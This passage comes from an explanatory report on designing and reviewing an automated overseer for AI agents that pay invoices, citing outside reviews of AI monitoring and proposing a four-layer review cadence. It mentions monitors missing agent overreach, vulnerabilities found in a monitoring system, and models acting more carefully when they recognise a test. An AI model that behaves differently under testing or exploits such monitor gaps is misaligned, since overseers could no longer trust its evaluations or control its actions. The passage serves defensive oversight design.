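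The company can also give the overseer much less authority than the agents. The overseer needs to read payments and notes, and to block or suspend, but it doesn't need to make payments or grant or extend permissions. If it fails, it may miss a fraud or stop legitimate payments, but it can't steal anything.

The reviewer doesn't have to be better than the overseer at judging individual actions, and the tester study suggests that most people would be worse. The reviewer's job is to ask questions the overseer can't settle about itself, such as whether it still runs on every payment, what it has missed and whether anyone has changed it.

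They shouldn't rely on the vendor's summary to answer those questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The reviewers, from the evaluator METR, agreed as their best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

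That review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Since the finding was unwelcome to Anthropic, there is little reason to think the veto softened it much. The manufacturing company should likewise ask its overseer's vendor for the overall miss rate and examples of misses.

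Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section for Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well find errors in such a document, but its review can't replace an outside one, because the document is partly about whether people can trust that model.

METR, an outside group, also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot exercise and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

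An overseer should be tested again after launch, because the agents, the invoices and the overseer's own model will all change. METR (2026), in a June progress report, similarly considers periodic assessments of a whole AI company more promising than single checks when a model is released. Some of the tests should look like ordinary work, because an overseer might be more careful when it recognises a test. In a March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) raised the concern that models' awareness of being tested weakens tests of their alignment.

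### A cadence with four layers

No single review interval suits both catching a three-minute fraud and finding a permission that nobody has needed since January. The company can combine four checks, each with its own trigger.

| When | What the check covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before each payment or edit | Whether the action falls within the grant | The automated overseer, with fixed limits that it can't override |
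| At the start and end of each task | What the agent may do for this task, and whether that authority has ended | A clerk at the start; software at the end |
| At each change of model, prompt or tools | Whether the agent and the overseer still pass their earlier tests | Software runs the tests; the sponsor decides |
| At a maximum interval | Whether the grant should still exist | The head of accounts payable |

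The evidence is strongest for checking each action. The classifier's error rates were measured on real work as well as invented attacks, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. But all of that evidence comes from coding, and even there the classifier missed about one in six cases of real overreach. The company should test its own overseer on old invoices before relying on it, and keep making the phone calls about bank details.

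The evidence for checking each task is less direct. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, though possibly for reasons other than careful reading. The classifier's main error is a better reason to check each task, because with an approved list of invoices the overseer does not have to guess what the clerk meant. Ending the agent's authority when the task ends also prevents leftover permissions, such as permission to edit supplier records.

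The laboratory experiments on drift support checking an agent whenever its model or prompt changes. Rerunning a saved set of invoices costs very little, so the check is worth doing even if most changes are harmless.

The maximum interval has the least direct evidence, because nobody has measured how many failed justifications an automated overseer would never notice. If it would never notice one in ten, a failure that only a person can find occurs about once every 5,000 days. If a thorough review costs $650 and the harm is the same $400 a day, the basic formula gives an interval of 127 days, or about four months. If the overseer would never notice four in ten, the interval falls to about two months.

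The automated overseer can review the grant every two days between thorough reviews. Until someone has measured how often the overseer is wrong, it should only send questions to the head of accounts payable, and its approval shouldn't postpone the next thorough review. If nobody completes that review on time, the agent's permission to pay should lapse, and the overseer should not be able to extend it.
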